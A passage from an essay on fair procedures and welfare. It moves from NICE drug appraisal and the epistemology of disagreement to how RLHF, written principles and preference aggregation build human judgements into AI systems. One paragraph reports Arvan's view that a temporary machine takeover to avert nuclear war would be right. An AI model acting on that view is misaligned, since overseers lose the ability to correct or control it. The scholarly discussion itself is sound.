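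NICE does well on publication, with one exception. It published the four experts' reports and the studies of who would lose from the new values. But its claim that the change is unlikely to do much harm to patients' access relies partly on confidential prices. A patient with colitis has to take NICE's word for this, which Rawls thought citizens should not have to do.

Most people would accept that longer life and better health are relevant reasons, but they may not accept that these are the only ones. NICE itself does more than add up QALYs, since it multiplies the gains from treating the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. A utilitarian who thinks a QALY is worth the same to everyone will object to the multiplier, while others will think it is too small.

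NICE's record on revision is mixed. It refused a doubtful value set, supported a better study and then changed its methods, which is the kind of correction Mill had in mind. But the change came about ten years after the doubtful set was first released, and until then NICE used preferences from the early 1990s. It will not reopen old recommendations just because the values have changed, so patients may keep a medicine that NICE would refuse if it were assessed today. Appeals concern one recommendation at a time, so they are a poor way to challenge a value set or threshold that applies to all of them.

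NICE meets the enforcement condition most clearly. Courts can hold it to its own procedures, and the NHS in England must normally fund the medicines it recommends.

### When the fair verdict does harm

None of the four conditions guarantees that a decision produces more welfare than the alternative. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and his colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS gained one extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. Other economists dispute the figure. If it is right, and the health budget is fixed, spending £30 million on a new drug at £30,000 per QALY gains 1,000 QALYs and takes away about 2,300 from other patients. The committee could publish its reasons, hear every objection and have its decision upheld on appeal, and the decision would still cause a net loss of about 1,300 QALYs.

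The people who would benefit from the new drug know that they would, and their doctors and the drug's manufacturer can speak for them. Those who lose may be patients who wait longer for a scan and never learn why. A process can give everyone who turns up a fair hearing and still neglect people who don't know that the decision affects them.

The government, not NICE, decided to raise the threshold. NICE (2025) then told its board that the health department planned to take powers to direct NICE to use the new figures. NICE's chief executive said that government should decide how much to spend in a tax-funded service, and that the new threshold was meant to help the life sciences industry as well as patients. On Waldron's view, an elected government has a strong claim to make that choice. Bentham would have asked what the industry stood to gain, and Daniels and Sabin would ask whether supporting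 drug companies is a relevant reason for deciding which patients to treat.

A patient with ulcerative colitis might agree that a fair procedure should settle what the NHS pays for, and still think that NICE should have valued her illness by asking people who have it. A taxpayer might want the general public to value it, and a third person might leave the decision to Parliament. All three could share the same welfare standard. To settle their disagreement by a fair procedure, they would first have to agree on which procedure to use, and NICE could not reasonably ask its own committees to choose it.

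## Choosing the referee, and accepting a verdict one thinks wrong

The colitis patient, the taxpayer and the defender of Parliament could each pick the referee they expected to produce the most welfare, and still pick different ones. They could appoint a commission to choose for them, but a commission of patients would probably choose differently from a commission of taxpayers, so somebody would have to decide who sits on it. At every step, people who disagree about welfare may also disagree about which arrangement produces more of it.

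Because of this regress, the rule "choose whichever referee does the most good" will not end a dispute unless the parties already agree about something else. People can still choose a referee, and they do so all the time.

### Agreeing on a method before the case

People who disagree about a case may still agree about how to decide it. Two groups of economists agreed about little in their dispute over the EQ-5D-5L values, but both could suggest names for the panel of outside experts.

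People can agree on a method for settling disputes more easily when nobody can predict whom it will favour. Suppose the council must let a panel of either doctors or engineers choose between the clinic and the pipes. If everyone expects the doctors to pick the clinic and the engineers to pick the pipes, the councillors will divide over the panels as they did over the projects. But if the panel will also rank the next twenty projects, from bus lanes to flood walls, a councillor who wants the clinic cannot be sure which panel will suit her better overall. She and her opponents may all prefer the panel with the better record of forecasting costs.

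This fails when the disagreement affects every case. A councillor who thinks welfare is only pleasure will expect a panel that agrees with her to do better on all twenty projects, and one who counts achievement will expect that panel to do worse. Adding projects doesn't make either councillor less sure which panel she wants.

### Rules that would choose themselves

The regress would also stop at a rule that selects itself. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study societies that vote on their own voting rules. In their model, a constitution has one voting rule for ordinary business and may have another for changing the constitution. They call a constitution self-stable if a society following its rules would not vote to change it, and they argue that only self-stable constitutions will last.

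Suppose a council of nine needs five votes to approve a project, and uses the same rule to change its rules. Five councillors fear expensive mistakes and would rather require six votes. They can vote to replace the five-vote rule, and the four who liked it cannot then bring it back. The council could have protected the five-vote rule by requiring seven votes for any change to its rules, but then most of its members would be stuck with a rule they wanted to replace.

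Now suppose one of the five changes her mind, so that five councillors prefer the five-vote rule and four prefer the six-vote rule. If the council starts with the five-vote rule, the four don't have enough votes to change it, and if it starts with the six-vote rule, the five don't either. Both rules are self-stable, so the council can't use self-stability to choose between them.

A terrible rule can also select itself. A rule that the mayor decides everything, including who decides, will last as long as the mayor wants to keep that power. Self-stability helps explain which arrangements survive, but a utilitarian wants to know which ones do the most good.

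### Keeping the referee one has

The lifeboat crew have no time to choose a coxswain, so they should probably obey whoever is already at the tiller. Even people with plenty of time may have reason to keep a referee they would not have chosen.

Suppose a city committee makes twenty decisions a year and gets twelve right, or 60%. A proposed replacement would get fourteen right, or 70%. If the dispute over replacing the committee stops all decisions for a year, and making no decision is as bad as making a wrong one, the city loses twelve right decisions and then gains two a year. It would take six years to make up the loss. If the replacement would be right only 62% of the time, it would take thirty.

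This argument can unite people who want different replacements, because each may think the fight would do more harm than good. But it does not apply to people who have no need to act together, such as donors choosing charities, and it fails if the present referee is worse than none. It is also weak when the new arrangement will last a long time, since six years is a short wait for a better committee that will sit for fifty. And people who disagree about welfare may also disagree about how much better the replacement would be, and so about whether it is worth fighting for.

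### Sixty per cent right and eighty per cent sure

A referee is of little use unless people act on verdicts they think are wrong. Suppose a hospital committee recommends one of two treatments for each patient. A doctor who wants to do the most good forms her own opinion and can ignore the committee. The committee picks the better treatment 70% of the time. She picks it 60% of the time but believes the figure is 80%. Their errors are independent.

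With only two treatments, the doctor and the committee disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong.

| | In fact | As she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| She is right and the committee is wrong | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
| She is wrong and the committee is right | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| They disagree | 46% | 38% |
| Chance that she is right when they disagree | 18 ÷ 46 = 39% | 24 ÷ 38 = 63% |

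If the doctor always obeys the committee, 70 patients in every hundred get the better treatment. If she always follows her own judgement, 60 do, though she expects 80. So a doctor who cares only about her patients' welfare will defy the committee because she thinks this helps them, and ten fewer patients in every hundred will get the better treatment.

The loss from defying the committee does not depend on the errors being independent. Suppose she and the committee read the same journals, so that they are both right in 50% of cases and both wrong in 20%. They disagree in the other 30%, and she is right in a third of those. Defiance still leads to ten more wrong decisions per hundred patients, because the committee is right in 70% of cases and she is right in 60%.

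She might notice that she disagrees with the committee 46% of the time instead of the 38% she expected. She should conclude that somebody is less reliable than she thought, but she can't tell who from the rate alone. If she really were right 80% of the time and the committee only 57%, they would also disagree in 46% of cases. To find out which of them is making the mistakes, she has to look at what happened to the patients.

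Defiance may also weaken the arrangement. Suppose the better treatment gives a patient 100 more units of welfare than the worse one. When she and the committee disagree, she expects defiance to gain about 0.63 × 100 − 0.37 × 100 = 26 units, although on average it loses 22. If defying the committee does more than 26 units of other harm, she should obey even by her own estimate.

For example, other doctors may copy her. If they judge no better than she really does, each act of defiance also loses 22 units on average. Two such acts lose 44, which is more than she expects to gain. She can accept this argument without doubting her own judgement, as long as she believes that her colleagues overrate theirs.

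### Rules with and without exceptions

A utilitarian can also tell the doctor to follow a rule that usually does better than her own estimates. In *The Abusability Objection* (Chappell, 2023), the rule could be a heuristic, which she may override when she has more reliable information. It could also be a policy with no exceptions, such as requiring written consent before disclosing a diagnosis. Such a policy is worth adopting if every alternative, including trying to calculate the best action each time, would do worse overall.

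Always following the committee would help this doctor, but following it unless she is confident that it is wrong would not, because she is confident too often. Her judgement is wrong in 61% of these disagreements, so if she cares about the patient, she has reason to discount her belief that the committee's treatment is worse. Following the committee despite that belief need not mean that she cares more about the rule than about the patient.

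The complaint is much stronger when the doctor knows something the committee does not. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to her information. Elga imagines trusting a weather forecaster who doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. She forecasts a 5% chance of rain, but he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, if a patient once reacted badly to the recommended drug and the committee never heard about it, the doctor should ask what the committee would recommend if it knew. She can make this exception without thinking that she judges better than the committee. The hospital could write the exception into the policy, because anyone can check whether the reaction is in the patient's notes.

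Other exceptions are harder to define in advance. Chappell discusses someone who thinks he can stop a nuclear explosion only by torturing a suspect. A utilitarian can hold both that torture might be justified in such a case and that the law should punish anyone who commits it. If millions of lives depend on it, the torturer should be willing to go to jail, and if he isn't, we have reason to doubt him. A hospital could likewise discipline every doctor who overrules the committee, while accepting that a doctor may occasionally be right to do so. The threat would deter some doctors who were right, but it would also make the others think harder about how sure they were.

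### Disagreeing with an equal

Sidgwick thought that two equally competent people who disagree should both become temporarily neutral. Elga defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, with the example of two friends watching a horse race. Each thinks the other is as good a judge of races as she is. One becomes confident that horse A won, and the other that horse B did. Kelly (2010), one of the view's leading critics, describes it as requiring both friends to become agnostic about the winner until they get more evidence.

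Elga argues that it is absurd to favor one's own opinion when disagreeing with an equally good judge. Suppose a woman considers her friend as good a judge as she is, but stays 70% confident that she herself is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will think she was right in about seventy of them and conclude that she is the better judge, even though she has only compared their opinions and favored her own, without checking any results.

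His rule also covers people who are not equals. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself before thinking the question through, given whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know that your friend reasons badly in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer.

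This rule gives the wrong result for the overconfident doctor. She thinks she is right 80% of the time and the committee 70%, so before considering a particular patient, she would put her chance of being right in a disagreement at 63%. Under the rule, she keeps that figure when they disagree. Her mistake is in how she rates herself, and Elga acknowledges that he has no general account of how good we should take our advisers to be. The rule does forbid her to treat their disagreements as further evidence of her own skill.

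In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007), two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks they should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He also describes two doctors who have studied the same dangerously ill patient. One is 65% confident in theory A and 35% in theory B, and her colleague the reverse. The two theories require different treatments, and the one for theory A is excruciating. According to Christensen, the first doctor cannot say that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion as well as her own and then order the excruciating treatment anyway.

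If she moves to 50%, and each treatment works equally well when its theory is true, the pain is reason enough to reject her original choice. Giving both opinions equal weight can therefore settle what to do even when it leaves both people unsure of the facts, although it could not settle the matter for the two councillors who were each 90% sure.

Critics have tried to justify holding firm. Richard Foley argues that when someone I know little about disagrees with me, the disagreement itself can make that person seem unreliable to me. But the other person can say the same about me. Kelly argued in 2005 that it usually matters who has assessed the evidence correctly, so a friend who has read it properly need not give up a well-founded belief because another friend has misread it. This has some appeal as an account of who is being reasonable, but it doesn't help the doctor and the committee in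 practice, since both will think they are the ones who read the evidence properly.

The equal weight view gives less guidance when people disagree about values. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls and how much rights matter. When Ann sets aside her opinion about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal on this one. Elga thinks that if Ann sets those questions aside too, she has no basis left for rating Beth's moral judgement, and the equal weight view gives her no definite instruction.

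The councillors who disagree about whether achievement is part of welfare may be in the same position. Neither can rate the other's judgement about welfare without relying on her own view of it. Elga accepts that in practice people should defer most to those who already share their views on related matters. That is reasonable advice for someone forming an opinion, but it means each side in a deep dispute will trust a different referee.

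Philosophers who think we should move towards the opinions of our equals must apply that view to itself, because some of their equals reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that such views can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. He recommends moving towards our equals' opinions on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. A council does something similar if it lets five votes decide about a park but not about the voting rule. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he was less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent specialists shared it, though probably more confident than the view allowed.

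### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

The doctor who defied the committee had to worry about colleagues copying her. If she could defy it without anyone ever finding out, that worry would disappear and she would still expect to gain 26 units, so it is unclear why she shouldn't.

Sidgwick saw that utilitarianism leads to questions of this kind. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he noted that nobody doubts it is generally good for people to tell the truth, keep promises and obey the law, but that people often dispute whether to allow exceptions. An exception may do good if a few people make it and harm if everybody does. He concluded that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right. Most people reject that opinion, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to keep rejecting it, so he wrote that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret". If that proved difficult, he added,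 it might be good for most people to reject doctrines that were best confined to "an enlightened few".

Climate change is a modern case. One extra flight may make no difference to the harm from warming, but many people acting on that thought would make a large difference. Voiron and Puumala (2025) examine whether Sidgwick's idea could help utilitarians with this problem. A utilitarian might want the public to believe that every flight is wrong while privately thinking that her own does no harm, like Brandt's Frenchman with his extra gas.

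The philosopher Bernard Williams called this sort of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests a ruling class that follows one morality and teaches its subjects another. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (reprinted 2009) links the problem to a gap between the impartial theory and the dispositions that make someone the person she is. A utilitarian doctor may need to be honest by habit and conviction to do the most good, yet under her theory she should drop honesty when that would do more good. She is then both the governor who holds the theory and the subject who lives by a different morality.

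In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), that they accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Chappell adds that only an implausibly absolute theory could rule out secrecy in every possible case. Few people agree with Kant that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

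The same reasoning applies to public advice. If a charity asks a hundred people to give away half their income, and five agree, it raises two and a half incomes. If it asks for a tenth, and sixty agree, it raises six. The charity should ask for a tenth, even if it believes everyone ought to give half. It could still publish that belief alongside its figures, and many of the sixty might give anyway.

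De Lazari-Radek and Singer seem right that a welfare standard permits some secrets, but that does little to support a person who secretly overrules a referee. According to *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of their paper, Sidgwick divided society into enlightened utilitarians, who can live by refined rules with exceptions, and everyone else. In practice, people would have to decide for themselves whether they were enlightened. Suppose ten doctors at the hospital all believe they are right 80% of the time. Two of them are, and the other eight are right 60% of the time. If all ten secretly follow their own judgement instead of the committee's, which is right 70% of the time, then for every hundred patients each doctor treats, the two good judges together help 20 more and the other eight together help 80 fewer. At these rates, secret exceptions would do good on balance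 only if more than half of those who made them were as good as they believed.

The secret may also be discovered. If the resulting loss of trust in the hospital would do 1,000 units of harm, a 2.6% chance of discovery would cancel the doctor's expected gain of 26 units. Colleagues who know that she approves of secret exceptions may trust her less even if they never catch her, because they can't tell whether she is making one. Sidgwick's answer was to keep the doctrine itself quiet, although his own book had already made it public.

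A doctor who defies the committee openly at least lets the hospital check her judgment. For every hundred patients, its records would show about 46 disagreements, and follow-up might eventually reveal that she was right in only 18 of them. If she hides those cases, her colleagues cannot correct her, and she may go on believing that she is right 80% of the time.

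## How human judgements enter an AI system's evaluation of outcomes

Suppose the hospital replaces its committee with a program that recommends a treatment for each patient. Somebody still has to decide what the program counts as a better outcome, even though the program may seem impartial because it has no friends to favour and no career to protect. If it ranks treatments by the years of life they add, a patient in constant pain can object that the ranking leaves out what matters most to her, and more computing power would not resolve that objection.

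Designers have two main ways to build human judgements into an AI system. *Machine ethics* is the attempt to give the system explicit means of moral evaluation, such as a list of duties to weigh. *Value alignment* is the attempt to make the system behave in accordance with human values, often by training it on people's judgements of its outputs. A designer who uses machine ethics has to write the moral judgements down, so a critic can find them. In value alignment, people do much of the judging through thousands of small choices, and they may never learn how those choices affect the system.

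### Whether to remove a photograph

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In evaluation, the system identifies the morally relevant features of each option and compares the options on those features. In assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In the decision stage, it selects a permissible option and carries it out.

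Their example is a program that must decide whether a social media company should remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the 1972 photograph of a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The program has a list of facts about the post, including the hour it appeared and the name of its author. The designers treat three of these facts as morally relevant and mark whether each counts for or against an option.

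| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Removing the post gets one plus and leaving it up gets two. If the designers permit any option with at least two pluses, the program has to leave the post up. If they forbid any option with a minus, it can't do either. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the program could then pick the least objectionable option, ask a person, or put off the decision. But putting off the decision favors leaving the post up, because a post that is already online stays there in the meantime.

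The designers didn't mark one of the listed facts, which is that the photograph shows a living person. Suppose they now decide that it counts for removing the post and against leaving it up. If the program subtracts minuses from pluses, the score for removal rises from 0 to 1 and the score for leaving the post up falls from 1 to 0. The program now favours removal, although nobody has changed their mind about the other three facts.

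Baum and Slavkovik call this kind of adding up *value aggregation*. A system may also need *choice aggregation*, which combines different people's rankings of the options, and *uncertainty aggregation*, which averages over possible facts and moral views, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 60% chance that the historical record matters most, in which case leaving the post up is worth 2 more points than removing it. She gives a 40% chance to the view that the child's dignity matters most, in which case leaving it up is worth 4 points less. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the program should remove the post. If she were 70% sure of the first view, the average would be +0.2 and the post would stay. She could not find the right percentage by experiment. She also had to decide how a point on one moral view compares with a point on the other,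 much like choosing the weights for Anna's and Tom's utilities.

### Asking the users instead

A company that would rather not make these judgements might let its users vote on the photograph. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this relocates the moral choices instead of avoiding them. The company still has to decide who may vote, how to record and weigh their opinions, and which voting rule to use. It might count every user equally, give more weight to survivors of the war, or give Kim Phúc a veto. These arrangements could produce different verdicts, and the company has to choose one before it can hold the vote.

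They also think some decisions should not go to a vote. If a woman believes that nudity is wrong and wants her own phone to hide nude pictures, it should not matter what most people in the world think about nudity. They take this idea from Amartya Sen, who argued that certain choices belong to the individual. It makes the referee problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because a company can let each user hide a photograph but has to make one decision for everyone about whether to delete the post.

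Baum and Slavkovik are right that a vote doesn't remove the moral choices, but moving them can still help. People who will never agree about the photograph may still agree on a panel to rule on the next thousand posts, and the councillors might do the same for their next twenty projects. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject collective input, but they want designers to state their assumptions, let others challenge them, and keep the system open to revision.

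### Arvan on interpreting a principle

Designers can give a system one principle, such as "maximise happiness", instead of a long list of factors. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, points out that the system must then interpret "happiness", which philosophers understand in different ways. He presents the designers' choice as a trilemma. They can fix the interpretation, let the system choose one, or have it learn one from human behaviour, and he thinks all three go wrong.

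Fixed interpretations make the machine too inflexible. A robot forbidden to use physical force first couldn't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Its designers could add an exception for bridges, but people don't agree on which other exceptions to allow, and Arvan doubts that anyone could list them all.

Letting a machine interpret its rules flexibly gives it too much freedom. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer must not allow human beings to come to harm. It concludes that people harm one another whenever they are free, so it tries to enslave them for their own protection. Designers could forbid that interpretation, but Arvan imagines a future crisis in which only a temporary takeover by a machine would prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. He thinks the takeover would then be right, and expects other people to disagree. The designers would therefore have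 to settle a moral dispute to decide how much freedom of interpretation to allow.

A film is weak evidence about what real systems will do, but Arvan has a real example for the remaining option. Microsoft once released a chatbot that learned from its users, and in less than a day it was producing racist abuse, because a system that learns from what people do will learn cruel behaviour as well as kind behaviour.

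Arvan also criticises GenEth, a program that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built with the help of five ethicists. It derives general principles from cases that the ethicists have judged, such as whether a car should take control from a driver who is heading for a bale of hay. On 24 multiple-choice questions, its answers matched the ethicists' 88% of the time. Arvan objects that the questions were easy and that the percentage treats every mistake as equally serious. A system that gained one unit of welfare in each of 99 decisions and lost 1,000 in the hundredth would still score 99%.

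Arvan proposes building systems that simulate possible pasts and futures from different people's points of view, and that are designed to stay within the range of interpretations that "the moral community" has negotiated. That might prevent the worst interpretations of a rule. But somebody would have to decide who belongs to the community, and the community may be wrong, as it was about sex between men in 1785.

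### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Companies train chatbots in a way that most resembles Arvan's last option, except that the systems learn from people's judgements as well as their conduct. This is an improvement, since people often recognise a cruel answer even if they might have written one themselves. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading AI laboratories use it. In outline, it has four steps:

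1. A language model that has already learned from a large amount of text produces two answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, reads both answers and marks the better one. The company collects many such comparisons from many raters.
3. Engineers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which is a second model that gives any answer a score. They adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
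4. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, while limiting how far it can move from its original behaviour.

The third step usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The formula was designed for one person whose choices vary, so it treats a population split 60–40 as one person who picks A six times out of ten. The company then trains its chatbot to please this imaginary person, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

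### A majority that gains a little

Suppose that, compared with answer B, answer A makes 60% of raters better off by 1 unit of welfare and the other 40% worse off by 3 units. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B produces more welfare. But if every rater picks the answer that is better for them, 60% of the labels will be for A. The reward model then gives A the higher score, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give that answer.

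The labels would be the same if the minority's loss were much smaller or much larger.

| Loss to each of the 40% | Average effect of A | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | +0.4 | 60% |
| 3 units | −0.6 | 60% |
| 300 units | −119.4 | 60% |

Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a million of them would show the same split in all three rows. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that any method of turning such comparisons into scores will fail to rank the answers by average welfare for some population, even with unlimited data.

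Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poorer families, so most of the feedback favours leaving it out. That saves the richer students a few seconds of reading, but some of the poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

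Raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who don't, because how often they make mistakes depends on how much they have at stake. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so that people choose almost at random when two answers are nearly equally good for them and reliably when the difference is large. The 60% of raters who gain 1 unit from A then pick it 73% of the time, and the 40% who lose 3 units pick it 5% of the time. A's share of the labels is 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 5% = 46%, so B wins, which is the right result because B produces more total welfare.

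This does not reliably fix the problem. If the majority is 70% instead of 60%, A gets about 53% of the labels, even though its average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If the minority's loss then rises from 3 units to 300, A still gets about 51%, because the minority already rejected A almost every time and the larger loss can barely change their labels. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds the same pattern in a population with two types of user, and shows that the harm from the standard method can be arbitrarily large.

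### A Borda count that nobody chose

With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on which answers the raters compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is unavailable to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They prove that when raters differ in hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins if every pair comes up equally often.

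Suppose the raters in the first example also see a third answer, C. Sixty per cent rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although most raters still prefer A to B. That result is better for welfare in this example, but only by luck. An engineer who left C out of the comparisons would have trained the chatbot to give A, probably without realising that this was a choice about whose interests should count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the formula that engineers use in training to a "hidden ballot box".

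As in other elections that use the Borda count, voters can gain by lying. If the 60% who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%. Researchers have looked for rules under which nobody can gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines one such rule, random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the example, however, it would still choose A 60% of the time.

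Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on real comparisons Anthropic had collected. In half of them, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model received the choices without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

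| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Trained on both | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, gives a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13% | 66% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide when some raters would love an answer and others would hate it. The researchers roughly halved the rate of harmful choices, with little loss of helpfulness, by judging each answer on a score near the bottom of its range. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be. A company that always judged answers by the raters who liked them least would produce a chatbot that avoids every subject on which people disagree, including some that a minority badly needs to hear about.

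### How much welfare can the method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss with a ratio called *distortion*. It is the highest average welfare that any training could achieve divided by the average welfare that a given method achieves, in the population where the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the average welfare that was possible.

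They put each person's welfare from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and use a number β (beta) for how consistently people choose the answer that is better for them. When β is 0, people choose at random, and the higher it is, the fewer mistakes they make. If each person provides only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

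| β | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.1 | Lowest possible distortion | Most welfare any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently because, as in the example with answers A and B, people who almost never make mistakes give the same label whether they care a little or a lot.

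For large β, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. Gölz and colleagues found that it can grow exponentially with β when engineers limit how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, as they do in practice. A different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, gets as close to the minimum as possible. It chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. This protects the average better across all possible populations, but it doesn't help the 40% who lose 3 units each, because with only A and B available and 60% of the labels for A, the method chooses A every time.

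Its guarantee covers only the average of the whole population, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, so a subgroup could do very badly. That paper examines whether the same guarantee could hold for many groups at once if a chatbot varied its answers using information about each user, such as saved instructions. This could help the students who need the Pell Grant if the chatbot can identify them. But the designers must specify the groups in advance, so a minority they haven't thought of gets no protection.

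Nika Haghtalab, one of the three researchers behind the exponential result, has since returned to it with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. The paper re-examines RLHF when engineers cap the scores that the reward model can give, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". It focuses on the mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those that the language model would have given before this training. The worst figures may therefore be due more to how engineers collect the data and set up the training than to learning from comparisons as such.

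These results all concern the worst populations that mathematicians can construct. They don't show how much welfare today's chatbots lose. To find that out, someone would have to measure how much each answer helps or harms the people who receive it, a task that raters were meant to make unnecessary for companies.

### When the raters' own judgements go round in a circle

A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it has to put all the answers in order from worst to best. People's moral judgements don't always have an order. Suppose a rater compares three possible futures for a planning system:

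- In the first, a million people have a welfare level of 50.
- In the second, the same million people have a level of 51, and another 99 million people exist at a level of 1, where life is barely worth living.
- In the third, there are 100 million people, all at a level of 2.

She may think the second is at least as good as the first, since the original million gain and the others have lives worth having. She may think the third is better than the second, because it has more total welfare, equally shared. But she may think the first is far better than the third, where nobody's life is very good. Many thoughtful people share each of these judgements, but no set of scores can fit all three.

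Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems about ranking outcomes. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that training a system on human choices doesn't avoid them, because the raters' choices will contain the same conflicts between judgements. The reward model will still produce a ranking, but that ranking will contradict at least one of the raters' judgements, without any indication of which.

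Eckersley would let a system treat some comparisons as uncertain. He proves that breaking such a circle requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open. If the rater gives up only her view about the first and third futures, her other two judgements still imply that the third is better than the first. The system then needs a way to act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or ask a person, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

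### Writing the principles down

Companies use written principles as well as human raters. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Anthropic also developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using written principles, doing part of the work that human raters would otherwise do.

Written principles have an advantage over a reward model because the public can read and criticise them. A parent who dislikes what a chatbot said about lead in drinking water can object to a specific principle, but she cannot learn much from a million anonymous labels. However, the people who write the principles take over some of the raters' power and face the same disagreements. If they tell the model to give the answer that leaves people best off, the answer still depends on whether a cheerful child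 exposed to lead has lost anything. If they tell it to stay neutral, they must decide which questions are open enough to deserve neutrality. They also need a rule for cases in which the AI company, a business that uses the model and the user want different things.

### An audit of who picks the rule

People also ask language models to settle small disputes directly. Two friends might give a chatbot their opinions of five restaurants and ask where to eat. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what models do when the answer depends on how they combine the two people's preferences. In one test case, the friends rated five options from 0 to 10.

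| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, and option D is best for whichever person does worse. If the ratings measure welfare on the same scale for both people, C is best by a welfare standard, but someone who cares most about the worse-off person would choose D.

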